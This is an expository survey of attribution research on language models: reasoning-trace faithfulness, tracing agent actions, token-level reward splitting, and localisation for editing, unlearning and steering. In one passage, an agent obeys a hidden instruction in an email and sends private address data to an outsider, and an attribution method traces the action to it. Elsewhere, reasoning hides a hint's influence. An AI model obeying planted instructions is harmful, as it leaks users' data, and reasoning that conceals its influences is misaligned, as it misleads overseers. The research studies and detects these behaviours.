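Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose measures of faithfulness for a whole trace that don't require a planted hint. They argue that in a faithful trace, the prompt affects the answer only through the written reasoning. The reasoning should have three properties: sufficiency (it is enough to determine the answer), completeness (it contains everything in the prompt that bears on the answer) and necessity (changing it changes the answer).

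| Measure | Property | Calculation | In a more faithful model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Sufficiency | A separate model's uncertainty about A when it sees only C | Lower |
| KL-DE | Completeness | Change in the prediction of A after blocking its attention to P | Lower |
| Grad-DE | Completeness | P's share of the total gradient of the answer's loss | Lower |
| KL-Nec | Necessity | Change in the prediction of A after blocking its attention to C | Higher |
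| Grad-Nec | Necessity | C's share of the same total gradient | Higher |

To check the measures, researchers compared Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Four large language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. They found that it did in 89.4 per cent of cases for Qwen and 54.3 per cent for DeepSeek, so the measures should rate Qwen as more faithful. Entropy and both gradient measures did. KL-Nec also showed a significant difference between the models, but in the wrong direction, because blocking the reasoning changed Qwen's predictions less than DeepSeek's.

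Jia and colleagues conclude that KL-Nec is biased and unreliable by itself. One possible reason is that the hint stays in the prompt when the mask hides the reasoning, so a model that readily follows hints can still give the hinted answer.

The evidence for the gradient measures is also weak. Only two models were compared, and a meaningless measure would have an even chance of ranking them correctly. Testing more questions makes the difference between these two models more certain, but it doesn't show that the measure would rank other models correctly. Grad-DE and Grad-Nec are shares of the same total, so they don't confirm the result independently. Reasoning length could also affect the scores, because longer reasoning has more tokens over which to add up gradients.

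The external standard is also debatable, because it depends on whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In the experiment by Macar and colleagues, a hint affected the answer through reasoning that never mentioned it. The judges would call such a trace unfaithful, even though influence does pass from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer.

### Finding what prompted an agent's action

An agent's transcript mixes user messages, stored memories, tool results and the agent's own thoughts. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that gives a refund to a customer who asked about a delayed parcel, because its memory contains earlier refunds that earned high ratings. They trace such actions first to components of the transcript and then to individual sentences.

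The component stage reveals the transcript one component at a time and measures how likely the final action a would be if the agent took it immediately:

gainᵢ = log p(a | components 1 to i) − log p(a | components 1 to i − 1)

The sentence stage takes the components with the largest gains and scores each sentence s by necessity plus sufficiency. With H as the transcript up to the end of that component,

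Drop(s) = log p(a | H) − log p(a | H without s)

Hold(s) = log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | H)

The term log p(a | H) cancels when the two are added, so the combined score is log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | H without s). It compares the sentence alone with everything except the sentence, and it handles repetition better than leave-one-out. In the earlier example of two passages with the same date, each passage scores 0 and an irrelevant passage would score −2.20, whereas leave-one-out gives all three a 0.

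The component stage adds text in order, so later steps can't mask the influence of earlier ones. But it resembles forcing an immediate answer and can miss the same things. In the expense example, "$550" may stay unlikely right after "The invoice is in euros" and become likely only after the conversion, so the conversion would get the credit.

The researchers built eight transcripts with Llama-3.1-70B. In one, an email contained a hidden instruction to send private address data to an outsider, and the agent followed it. The method ranked the email as the decisive component and the instruction as the email's most influential sentence.

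They also had five people mark the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and counted as correct only those that all five marked. The two-stage method's own score ranked one of these sentences first 93.75 per cent of the time, compared with 81.25 per cent for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. Those percentages correspond to 15 and 13 out of 16, too small a difference to rank the methods. Unanimous choices are also likely to be the obvious ones, and the annotators were judging plausibility. The comparison covers only sentences within the components that the first stage had already selected, so it doesn't test that stage.

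### Following links back through a conversation

In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) score links between turns, where a turn is one message, tool call or tool result. In their main example, an airline's agent tells a customer that "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". The agent had decided this four turns earlier, using the customer's health reason and an insurance field in a booking record. Flat attribution, their term for scoring the whole conversation at once, gave the highest score to a message that confirmed the cancellation and did not mention insurance.

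Their method works backwards from the statement:

1. Score the earlier sentences for their influence on the statement, give each turn the score of its best sentence, and keep the top three turns.
2. If a turn came from the user or the system prompt, stop there.
3. If it is a tool result, go to the call that produced it.
4. If the agent wrote it, repeat the process with that turn as the text to explain, up to a depth of eight links.
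5. Drop any link that scores less than 85 per cent of the strongest link from the same turn.

They tested this on MTCABench, which contains 3,970 statements from 685 conversations with tool-using agents. The table shows averages across four small open models on the larger part of the benchmark, which comes from simulated airline and retail customer service. Edge F1 is the F1 score for the links, and source recall is the share of original sources that the trace reaches. Both are percentages.

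| Scorer | Edge F1, flat | Edge F1, recursive | Source recall, flat | Source recall, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 18.8 | 52.5 | 15.4 | 86.9 |
| AT2 | 18.1 | 54.5 | 19.9 | 86.2 |
| ContextCite | 17.1 | 48.6 | 24.0 | 78.2 |
| Similarity of meaning | 10.3 | 14.7 | 39.8 | 76.5 |

Each ContextCite call took 64 forward passes over the conversation, and the recursive version makes a new call for every turn it explains. With one of the models, this took 70 seconds per statement, compared with about 1.2 seconds for recursive average attention.

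The method in the last row is a useful control because it compares sentence embeddings and doesn't measure the model's behaviour. It still reached 76.5 per cent of the original sources, so high source recall is weak evidence that a method has found what influenced the agent. The traces averaged about 18 turns in conversations that averaged 27, which makes it easier to include the right sources, though pruning removes some links before scoring. Running the same procedure with random scores would show how much recall comes from visiting so many turns.

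Edge F1 separates the scorers better. But about a third of the gain for average attention comes from the fixed rule that links each tool result to its call, and the instructions for writing the gold labels contain the same rule. The invoice-number problem can also arise, because after the first link Tokengeist explains each entire turn, including parts irrelevant to the original statement.

#### What the gold labels record

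GPT models wrote the gold graphs. They were instructed to include an earlier turn only if the later one would be wrong or incomplete without it. This definition is counterfactual, but the models applied it by reading the transcript, and nobody changed a turn to see what the agent would do. Three of the authors reviewed 100 graphs from the first annotating model and accepted 95, some with minor faults. Three later models, given improved instructions, agreed closely on which turns to include. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their results measure agreement with this annotation standard, not with the model's internal causes.

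A careful reader can work out where the information for a refund promise should have come from, but the agent may have made the promise because such promises are common in its training data. It may also have copied a customer number from a tool result when the graph lists the customer's own message as the source. GPT-4.1 wrote the agent's side of the customer-service conversations, while the attention scores came from other models. Recursion still helped when two of those models traced conversations they had generated themselves, but the gold labels for those conversations came from the same graphs.

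### Changing the earlier turn

Research on failed agent runs has used interventions more, partly because labels for individual steps are expensive and often ambiguous (*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, 2026). Under the usual definition, given in *DoVer* (2025), an error is decisive if replacing it with a correct action would have made the run succeed. *AgenTracer* (2025) applies this definition by replaying runs with corrected actions to find the decisive step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) changes the request at the suspected step and observes the next three steps.

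A successful correction doesn't prove that the original step caused the failure, since good advice might have rescued the run at several points. Giving equally good advice at a different step would help test this.

In the airline example, an experimenter could change the insurance field in the booking record so that the customer has no insurance, then let the agent continue. The simulated tools would have to give answers consistent with the change. The experimenter would also need to repeat the original version to allow for random variation between runs. If the agent promises an insurance refund in 18 of 20 runs with the original field and 3 of 20 with the altered one, the field's total effect is 75 percentage points. If the promise instead still appears in about 18 of the 20 altered runs, this agent did not depend on the field, even if the gold graph includes it.

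Another set of runs could keep the altered field but restore the agent's original message that the customer was eligible. If most of the promises return, that message is enough to carry the field's influence. Some runs may be hard to interpret, because the agent could notice that its message contradicts the record.

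## Dividing a reward among tokens

Developers also use influence scores to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a separate network called the reward model learns to predict which response in a pair they prefer. The language model then writes new responses, and a training algorithm raises the probability of those that the reward model scores highly.

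The reward model gives a single number for a whole response, which may be hundreds of tokens long. If a summary scores 8, that number doesn't show which tokens contributed to it. Training on such a "sparse" reward, given only at the last token, can be slow and unstable. Several methods therefore use influence scores to divide the reward among the tokens. These scores measure a token's effect on the reward model's output, not on what the language model writes.

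### Why the split doesn't change the best policy

A policy is a model's way of choosing tokens, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Suppose a four-token response earns a reward of 1, and a developer splits it in two ways:

| Split | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Total | Total if rewards lose 10% per token of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
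| Mostly on token 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.88 |

Without discounting, the response is worth 1 either way. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof of the general case. If dividing the reward leaves every response's total unchanged, every policy's expected total is also unchanged, so the best policy remains the best. The proof fails with discounting, because the value of a response then depends on which tokens receive the reward.

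The proof doesn't require the shares to be accurate. Even random shares would leave the best policy unchanged, as long as they added up to the original reward. Reaching the same optimum is therefore no evidence that the scores identify the tokens responsible for the reward. Reaching it sooner is weak evidence, because even an uninformative split gives the algorithm feedback earlier in the response. Because the best policy is unchanged, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) did not expect large improvements in final performance in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, except where steadier training helped the model reach a better policy.

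The proof also assumes that the algorithm maximises the total reward, but a common shortcut can break this assumption. PPO, the algorithm in both of these studies, evaluates each token by the rewards from that token onwards, because a token normally can't affect earlier rewards. But if the shares depend on the finished response, the last token can change the first token's share. Suppose the model has generated three tokens and there are two options for the fourth. One gives a total reward of 1, all credited to token 1, and the other gives 0.5, all credited to token 4. At token 4, PPO compares 0 with 0.5 and favours the worse response. With an even split, it would compare 0.25 with 0.125 and favour the better one.

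A method called RED avoids this problem. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) describes RED as giving each token a reward equal to the change in the reward model's score when that token is added. Later tokens can't alter that reward. The token rewards add up to the final score minus the score of an empty response, which depends only on the prompt.

### Shares from attention and Shapley values

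Chan and colleagues take the shares from the reward model's attention. With r as the reward for the whole response, token t receives

rewardₜ = β × aₜ × r, plus (1 − β) × r if t is the last token

Here aₜ is the reward model's last-layer attention to token t when it computes the reward, averaged over heads and rescaled so that the weights for the response's tokens add up to 1. The number β sets how much of the reward to spread out. The token rewards add up to r for any β, and Chan and colleagues don't discount, so the method meets both conditions of the proof. It takes almost no extra computation, because the reward model has already calculated the attention. However, attention is never negative, so if a response earns a positive reward, the method can't penalize its bad parts.

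SCAR, Cao and colleagues' method, replaces aₜ × r with a Shapley value. It splits the response into pieces and values each set of pieces by the reward model's score when the rest of the response is blank. Each piece receives its Shapley value when the model finishes writing it. These Shapley values add up to r if an entirely blank response counts as 0, so SCAR also meets the conditions.

The pieces can be tokens, grammatical phrases or sentences. SCAR limits the number of scores it needs by arranging the pieces in nested groups. When it works out one piece's share of the reward, it mostly adds or removes other groups whole. On the summarisation task, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with tokens and 7 with phrases. The rewards were similar, but each version was run only once.

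In one example, a film review with a total reward of 10 ends by calling the film a "deeply powerful and moving story". SCAR gives "moving" 4.0 and "powerful" 2.2, and some earlier words receive negative rewards. Splitting the reward by attention gives much of the credit to the final full stop. SCAR's Shapley split looks more sensible, which makes it more plausible but doesn't show that it is faithful.

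Zhang (2025) argues in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* that scoring partial responses produces inaccurate rewards, because the reward model was trained on complete ones, and that SCAR resolves this problem. But SCAR also scores incomplete responses, with blanks in place of the missing text. Cao and colleagues list this as a limitation, since the method assumes that the reward model can score such text meaningfully.

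#### Comparison with an even split

Both teams included a control that divides the reward evenly among all tokens. They trained models to write positive film reviews, summarise Reddit posts and give helpful answers. Chan and colleagues report the average reward during training, which reflects how fast the model learns as well as the final reward it reaches, while Cao and colleagues report the reward on new prompts after training.

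| Task | Study | Sparse reward | Even split | Influence-based split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Chan and colleagues | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 (attention) |
| Film reviews | Cao and colleagues | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 (Shapley) |
| Summaries | Chan and colleagues | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 (attention) |
| Summaries | Cao and colleagues | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 (Shapley) |
| Helpful answers | Chan and colleagues | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 (attention) |
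| Helpful answers | Cao and colleagues | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 (Shapley) |

For helpful answers, splitting the reward evenly achieved 86 per cent of the gain from splitting it by attention, so most of that gain came from spreading the reward out. An automatic judge preferred the attention-trained model's answers to the sparse-reward model's 69 per cent of the time, but the researchers did not report this comparison for the even split. For summaries, the three averages were too close to tell apart.

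The film reviews are better evidence for attention, which beat both alternatives and needed fewer than half as many steps to match the best result from the sparse reward. Chan and colleagues also tried dividing the reward using the attention of the language model that was writing the reviews, which contains no information about the reward. This did only slightly better than the even split, which suggests that the reward model's attention contributed something useful. When they made the reviews longer, training on the sparse reward often collapsed, while every method that spread the reward, including the even split, stayed stable.

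The even split gave inconsistent results. In one study it did worse than the sparse reward on film reviews but better on helpful answers, and in the other it did the opposite, even though Cao and colleagues used Chan and colleagues' code for both tasks. The studies used different measures, which may explain some of the inconsistency, because a model can learn quickly and still end at a lower level. A developer can't assume from one experiment how much an even split will help in another.

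SCAR beat the even split on all three tasks, by 1.1 to 2.7 points. This is stronger evidence that how the reward is divided matters. But unlike the even split, SCAR concentrates the reward on a few pieces and sometimes gives a piece a negative share. Either difference could have helped, whether or not SCAR rewarded the right pieces.

### Learning how far to trust each score

Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, score tokens with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and with LIME. They treat both as noisy, so they also learn how much weight to give each one. With both methods, token t receives

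rewardₜ = (w₁ × SHAPₜ + w₂ × LIMEₜ) × r, plus w₃ × r if t is the last token

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. Before applying this formula, the method passes each set of scores through a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The token rewards therefore add up to r, and the method meets the conditions of the proof when there is no discounting.

The softmax also changes what the scores mean. In Koo and colleagues' example, "I like apples" earns a reward of 2.1, and its tokens have Shapley values of 0.32, 0.62 and 1.17. After the softmax, they would receive 0.45, 0.60 and 1.05, which keeps the order but makes the split more even. The effect is worse when the reward is negative. Suppose a response earns −1 because one token contributed +1 and another −2. The softmax gives the helpful token 95 per cent of the reward, so training would penalise it by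 0.95 and the harmful token by only 0.05, even though the scores are correct.

The researchers chose the weights by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to decide which weights to try next. They ran 25 trials, each on 80 training examples, and kept the weights that gave the highest reward on held-out prompts. The table shows results for two sets of prompts. The win rate is how often an automatic judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before reinforcement learning.

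| How the reward was split | Helpfulness: reward | Helpfulness: win rate | UltraFeedback: reward | UltraFeedback: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.6% |
| Attention | 6.24 | 51.4% | 4.42 | 61.4% |
| SHAP, fixed weight | 5.91 | 54.0% | 4.46 | 53.8% |
| LIME, fixed weight | 5.86 | 54.4% | 4.46 | 59.2% |
| SHAP and LIME, learned weights | 6.58 | 56.3% | 4.51 | 64.8% |
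| SHAP, LIME and attention, learned weights | 5.74 | 51.0% | 4.44 | 59.6% |

The combination of SHAP and LIME earned the highest reward on both sets. Adding attention to it lowered the helpfulness reward by 0.84, more than the combination's lead over the sparse reward, even though the search could have given attention a weight of zero. Koo and colleagues attribute the drop to too few trials. Whatever the cause, one run of the search is not enough to establish an improvement of 0.64.

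This study includes no even, random or shuffled split of the reward among tokens, so the gain could have come from spreading the reward or from the 25 rounds of tuning. A suitable control would run the same search on two sets of random scores.

### Replacing a token with a null token

For mathematical reasoning, developers can use a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, divide these step rewards further with a method called P2T. They define a token's influence as the fall in the step's reward when a "null" token, usually the one that models use as padding, takes its place:

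Iᵢ = R(E) − R(E with eᵢ replaced by e₀) ≈ ∇ᵢR · (eᵢ − e₀)

E is the list of token embeddings, eᵢ is the embedding of token i, and e₀ is the embedding of the null token. The approximation on the right uses the gradient ∇ᵢR to avoid a separate forward pass for every token. Like other gradient scores, it can be inaccurate for a change as large as replacing a token.

For a step with reward R, each token then receives

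rewardᵢ = R + η × R × |Iᵢ| / Σⱼ |Iⱼ|

The sum covers the tokens in the step, and η is 0.5 by default. Every token receives the full step reward R plus a share of a bonus, so the token rewards don't add up to R. A 10-token step receives 10.5R in total, and a 100-token step receives 100.5R. The method also adds these token rewards to the usual reward for a correct final answer. The invariance proof therefore doesn't apply, and P2T could change which policy is best.

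Wu and colleagues compared P2T with ordinary GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each question and rewards those that score above the group's average. The results below are Qwen2.5-Math-7B's averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct final answer only | 48.0% |
| Plus the step reward, the same for every token in the step | 50.6% |
| Plus a bonus divided by influence (P2T) | 53.8% |

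The middle row is an important control because the model gets the same information from the process reward model, but the tokens are not ranked. Wu and colleagues conclude that 3.2 of the 5.8 points came from dividing credit within steps.

That is a large effect for a small change in the rewards. In a 100-token step, the bonus raises the average token's reward by 0.5 per cent, though a single token that received the whole bonus would get 50 per cent more. Accuracy varied only from 53.2 to 53.8 per cent for values of η between 0.25 and 1. The experimenters sampled eight answers per test question, which reduces chance variation in the test but not in the training. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show whether a 3.2-point difference is unusual.

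Accuracy varied with the choice of null token, which is some evidence that the scores matter. It was 53.8 per cent with the padding token, 52.5 with the average embedding, 51.4 with zeros and 50.3 with the end-of-response marker. The end-of-response marker did no better than using no bonus at all (50.6 per cent), although the procedure was otherwise the same. Wu and colleagues suggest that inserting this marker affects the reward model's judgement of whether the response is complete, instead of just removing a token's content.

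The results for the sign of the scores are harder to explain. P2T uses absolute values, so in a step with a positive reward, a token that lowered the reward can still receive a large bonus. A version that penalised such tokens reached only 52.6 per cent, though one would expect accurate signs to help. Wu and colleagues think the bonuses and penalties may not have balanced within a step. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* found that direction was essential to its method, which also uses a reward model's gradients. Without the direction term, the trained model's win rates on two general-instruction benchmarks fell to between 1 and 2 per cent. The full method also beat P2T and RED on all four of the paper's measures.

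### Testing where the credit goes

Comparing against an even split tests whether dividing the reward unequally helps, but none of the four main studies used random or shuffled shares to test whether it matters which tokens receive the larger shares. Shuffling the shares among the tokens of each response before training would test this without changing the total reward for any response.

The shuffled version could do worse just because it moves credit away from the end of the response, where attention often puts it. Using the shares from another response, matched by relative position and rescaled to preserve the total, would control for this.

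Two other methods make such comparisons easier by fixing the total. *ARCA* (2026) uses weights that add up to 1 over a response, with an even split as the baseline, to separate the effect of redistributing credit from the effect of increasing it. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) divides several rewards at once, using weights that average 1. P2T would need a similar adjustment. Its bonus is already a fixed amount per step, though, so shuffling it within each step would be a fair test.

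The developer could also check P2T's scores directly, because P2T defines a token's influence as the change in reward when that token is replaced. On a sample of responses, the developer could replace each token in turn, measure the change and compare it with the gradient estimate. Training a model on the measured values would then show whether more accurate scores lead to better results.

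## Choosing where to edit or steer a model

Developers can use influence scores for a model's internal components to decide which one to change when they want to correct an outdated fact, remove someone's private data or change the model's tone. Experiments since 2023 have found that the component with the most influence is often no better a choice than others.

### Tracing a fact to a layer

Much of this research uses activation patching, the method that van Dort and Heuss used to find what triggers a citation. The best-known version for facts is causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

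1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The program saves the internal state at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, the program repeats the corrupted run but overwrites the state at one token and layer with the saved one. The remaining layers then run as normal.

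The score is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

restored share = [p(answer | noised subject, restored state) − p(answer | noised subject)] / [p(answer | original subject) − p(answer | noised subject)]

If restoring one state raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.5, the share would be 0.499 / 0.922, or 0.54. Repeating the third step for every token and layer shows where restoration works best. Experimenters usually restore several neighbouring layers at once.

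On average, restoration has the largest effect at the last token of the subject, in the early and middle layers. This pattern is especially clear for the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of a transformer that process each token separately, so Meng and colleagues edited facts there. Their method ROME changes the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a new answer, and a later method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers. Both work well, which seemed to support editing a fact where restoration has the most effect.

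### Does tracing predict edit success?

Hase and colleagues tested this idea on individual facts. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, could complete correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. The experimenters used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact at each of nine layers, and measured how much of the possible increase in its probability they achieved:

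rewrite score = [p(false answer) after − p(false answer) before] / [1 − p(false answer) before]

At layer 6, facts with larger tracing effects had slightly lower rewrite scores, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. In a regression, the choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

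ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The experimenters therefore also tested MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, one that changed a single layer and one that changed five, and defined four more editing problems. The table gives the largest increase in explained variance from adding tracing with any of the four methods.

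| Editing problem | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Make the model give a false answer | 0.2% |
| Tracing Reversal | Make it give the answer it gave when the subject was noised | 1.5% |
| Fact Erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 0.3% |
| Fact Amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 1.1% |
| Fact Forcing | Make it give the true answer even when the subject is noised | 3.2% |

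Fact Forcing has little practical use, but it matches causal tracing most closely because both try to recover the true answer from a noised subject. Even there, tracing added 3.2 percentage points to the explained variation with five-layer fine-tuning, and less than 1 point with ROME or MEMIT. Some of the other small gains are also hard to attribute to a lack of variation left to explain. With MEMIT on Tracing Reversal, the choice of layer explained only 21 per cent of the variation, yet tracing added just 0.6 points.

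The main result held for a second dataset, a second model and a localisation method that sets states to zero instead of restoring them. It also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

Using the trace of a particular fact to choose a better layer for editing that fact failed. Some layers may still be better places to edit than others, and average tracing results may still be useful. Those averages had led to layer 6, where ROME's mean rewrite score was 99 per cent.

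Averages are not always a good guide either. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares causal tracing with edit success across the layers of two models that write by filling in masked tokens. The correlation was 0.98 for LLaDA but only 0.33 for Dream, where edits worked well across a much broader range of layers than tracing suggested. Gradients and switching off MLPs gave very similar results to tracing in both models, so agreement between localisation methods did not show where to edit.

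### Why tracing and editing disagree

Tracing may find the wrong place. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that rewording a prompt about the Eiffel Tower changed the layer with the largest effect from 16 to 12 or 20. This example covers only one fact, but a method that finds where a fact is stored should not depend so much on the prompt's wording.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation by distinguishing the layers that look up a fact about the subject from later components that turn the fact into an answer. Tracing measures effects on the output, so it may favour the later components. Editing those components could block one route to the answer but leave the fact available by another.

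Researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict an athlete's sport from the model's internal states. They used the probes to find the lookup layers, where the model looks up facts about athletes, by choosing the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers to give a different sport. The edited models gave the new answer to multiple-choice questions, which the training had not used, more often than models edited in other places. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes. This recovered up to 63 per cent of the original answers for the other half after edits at traced components, but about 20 per cent after edits at the lookup layers.

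The comparison included random components with the same number of parameters, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the difference. However, the relearning result comes from one task. In the other tasks, the original facts were too easy or too hard to recover no matter where the experimenters made the edit.

Hase and colleagues prefer a different explanation. Tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact as it processes a prompt, while editing requires knowing where a change to the weights would best alter the answer. Because layers add information gradually, a change in one layer may override what several others contribute. On this view, a fact could be stored in many layers but happens to be stored in some of them. They admit that this would be surprising, because later layers depend on the right information from earlier ones. But it would explain why edits succeed where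 tracing finds little, even if tracing is accurate.

#### When random locations work as well

If an edit can override information stored elsewhere, a successful edit is also weak evidence that the behaviour is located at the edited location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this with truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They selected the 16 heads whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed adjustment to these heads made answers more truthful, while adjusting 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

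This may not show that the selected heads control truthfulness, because Wang and Veitch computed the adjustments from the same statistics they had used to select the heads. The method may therefore have suited those heads best. When they instead trained an adjustment for each set of heads, the random sets often did as well as the selected one, and about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were as effective as fine-tuning.

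Location still made some difference, because edits to the other 19 heads did not work as well. The selected heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. But a fair test of a location needs random locations as controls, with an edit optimised for each. Otherwise, a developer could mistake a method that suits one location for evidence that the location is special.

### Removing knowledge from a known place

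These explanations are hard to separate because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. Researchers who study unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a trained model, have addressed this by putting knowledge into weights they choose.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, used invented facts about fictional authors and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

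1. They trained a model on the facts it should keep.
2. They trained it on the facts it should later forget, but allowed changes to only a random 10 per cent of the vectors that MLPs use to store information.
3. They made it forget those facts by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10 per cent.

Unlearning with the right vectors had no reliable advantage over unlearning with random ones. With one common method on a Llama model, a combined measure of forgetting and retention was 0.619 for the right vectors and 0.625 for the random ones. Across four unlearning methods and both models, all the differences were small and none was significant. In a separate test, existing methods for locating knowledge did no better than random choices, but this experiment suggests that even perfect localisation might not have helped.

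Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about localisation in *LACUNA*. They planted invented people's private details in known weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, then used AUROC to measure whether three existing unlearning methods changed those weights more than others. The highest AUROC for email addresses in the smaller model was 0.515, barely better than guessing, even though one method suppressed the addresses well.

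They compared these methods with an "oracle", a simple unlearning method restricted to the weights where they had planted the details. It removed the email addresses about as well as the best existing method and preserved more of the other information. They then retrained each model on a separate set of private details and asked for the forgotten ones 200 times. The oracle model leaked the fewest email addresses, but the best existing method did equally well on phone numbers and driver's licences.

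The two studies are compatible if a change elsewhere can suppress knowledge but only a change in the right place erases it. Lee and colleagues measured forgetting and retention without trying to restore the knowledge, so they would not have seen this difference. Guo and colleagues' relearning results fit this explanation. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) also found that existing methods mostly suppressed knowledge and barely changed the vectors that encoded it, whereas ablating those vectors removed it.

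However, the evidence from Boglioni and colleagues is incomplete because the main comparison does not include the oracle's method restricted to a random set of weights of the same size. The oracle might have resisted retraining because of its method or because it changed few weights. In both studies, the planted knowledge may also be more concentrated than what a model learns in ordinary training.

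#### Comparing locations directly

Some developers still choose layers by tracing. *Moir* (2026) selects a block of layers this way for each of six models. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) edits a rule's formula and description in early layers and its examples in middle layers, because tracing gave different peaks for them. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats localisation as one input in choosing where to intervene, which better fits the evidence.

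A more direct way to choose is to make the edit in several places and compare the results. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) traces facts in Gemma-2-2B to a band of layers, but also applies the same 1,000 edits to eight candidate bands. Such a comparison should test rewordings of the edited facts and similar facts that should stay the same. If the aim is to erase something permanently, the comparison should also test whether the model can relearn it.

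### Steering a feature

Developers can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features seem to represent recognisable concepts. Steering means raising or lowering a feature's activation as the model runs. An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so an influence score could help a developer choose which to steer.

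In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested SHAP using GPT-2 Small and an SAE with 32,768 features. They trained probes to predict from the features whether a film review was positive, then used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the prediction. They then raised 116 of the features one at a time and measured the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

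Two rank correlations compare the scores with the steering effects. One compares only their sizes, while the other keeps the signs, so it shows whether the scores predict the direction of the effects.

| Probe | Score | Correlation for size | Correlation for direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Small neural network | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
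| Small neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |

(An asterisk marks a correlation that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.)

SHAP scores weakly predicted how much steering a feature would change the output, but not whether it would make the output more positive or more negative. The linear probe's weights predicted the direction of the change but not its size. The SHAP result for size is fragile, because no correlation stayed significant after correction when the experimenters repeated the test on ten random sets of 20 features. The study also covers only one small model and one task, and the scores describe influence on the probe, whereas steering measures influence on GPT-2.

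#### How averaging loses the sign

The formula for the linear probe shows why SHAP can give the wrong direction. Averaged over many reviews, a feature's score is

average SHAP score = probe weight × (mean activation in the test reviews − mean activation in the background reviews)

The test and background reviews come from the same dataset, so the difference between a feature's mean activations in the two sets may be little more than chance. Suppose a feature has a weight of +2 and mean activations of 0.49 in the test reviews and 0.50 in the background. Its average score is −0.02, which has the wrong sign for steering, because raising the feature still makes the probe's prediction more positive, as its weight indicates.

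The size may be better preserved because features whose activation varies widely tend to show larger differences by chance. The experimenters also raised each feature in proportion to its usual activation, so some of the correlation for size could come from this shared scale.

Scores for individual reviews kept more information about the direction of a feature's effect than average scores did. The experimenters switched off active features in 100 reviews and compared the effects with the scores. For the linear probe, the correlation for direction was 0.144 with each review's own scores and −0.311 with the averages. A correlation of 0.144 is still too weak to use for choosing how to steer a particular feature.

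#### Why a test of size is not enough

A test that correlates only the sizes of scores and effects cannot detect wrong signs, because reversing the sign of every score would leave the correlation unchanged. Suppose two features have scores of +4 and +3, and raising them changes the preference for "wonderful" by −4 and +3, so the sizes match perfectly. If the effects add up, a developer who raises both features to make the output more positive will instead lower that preference by 1.

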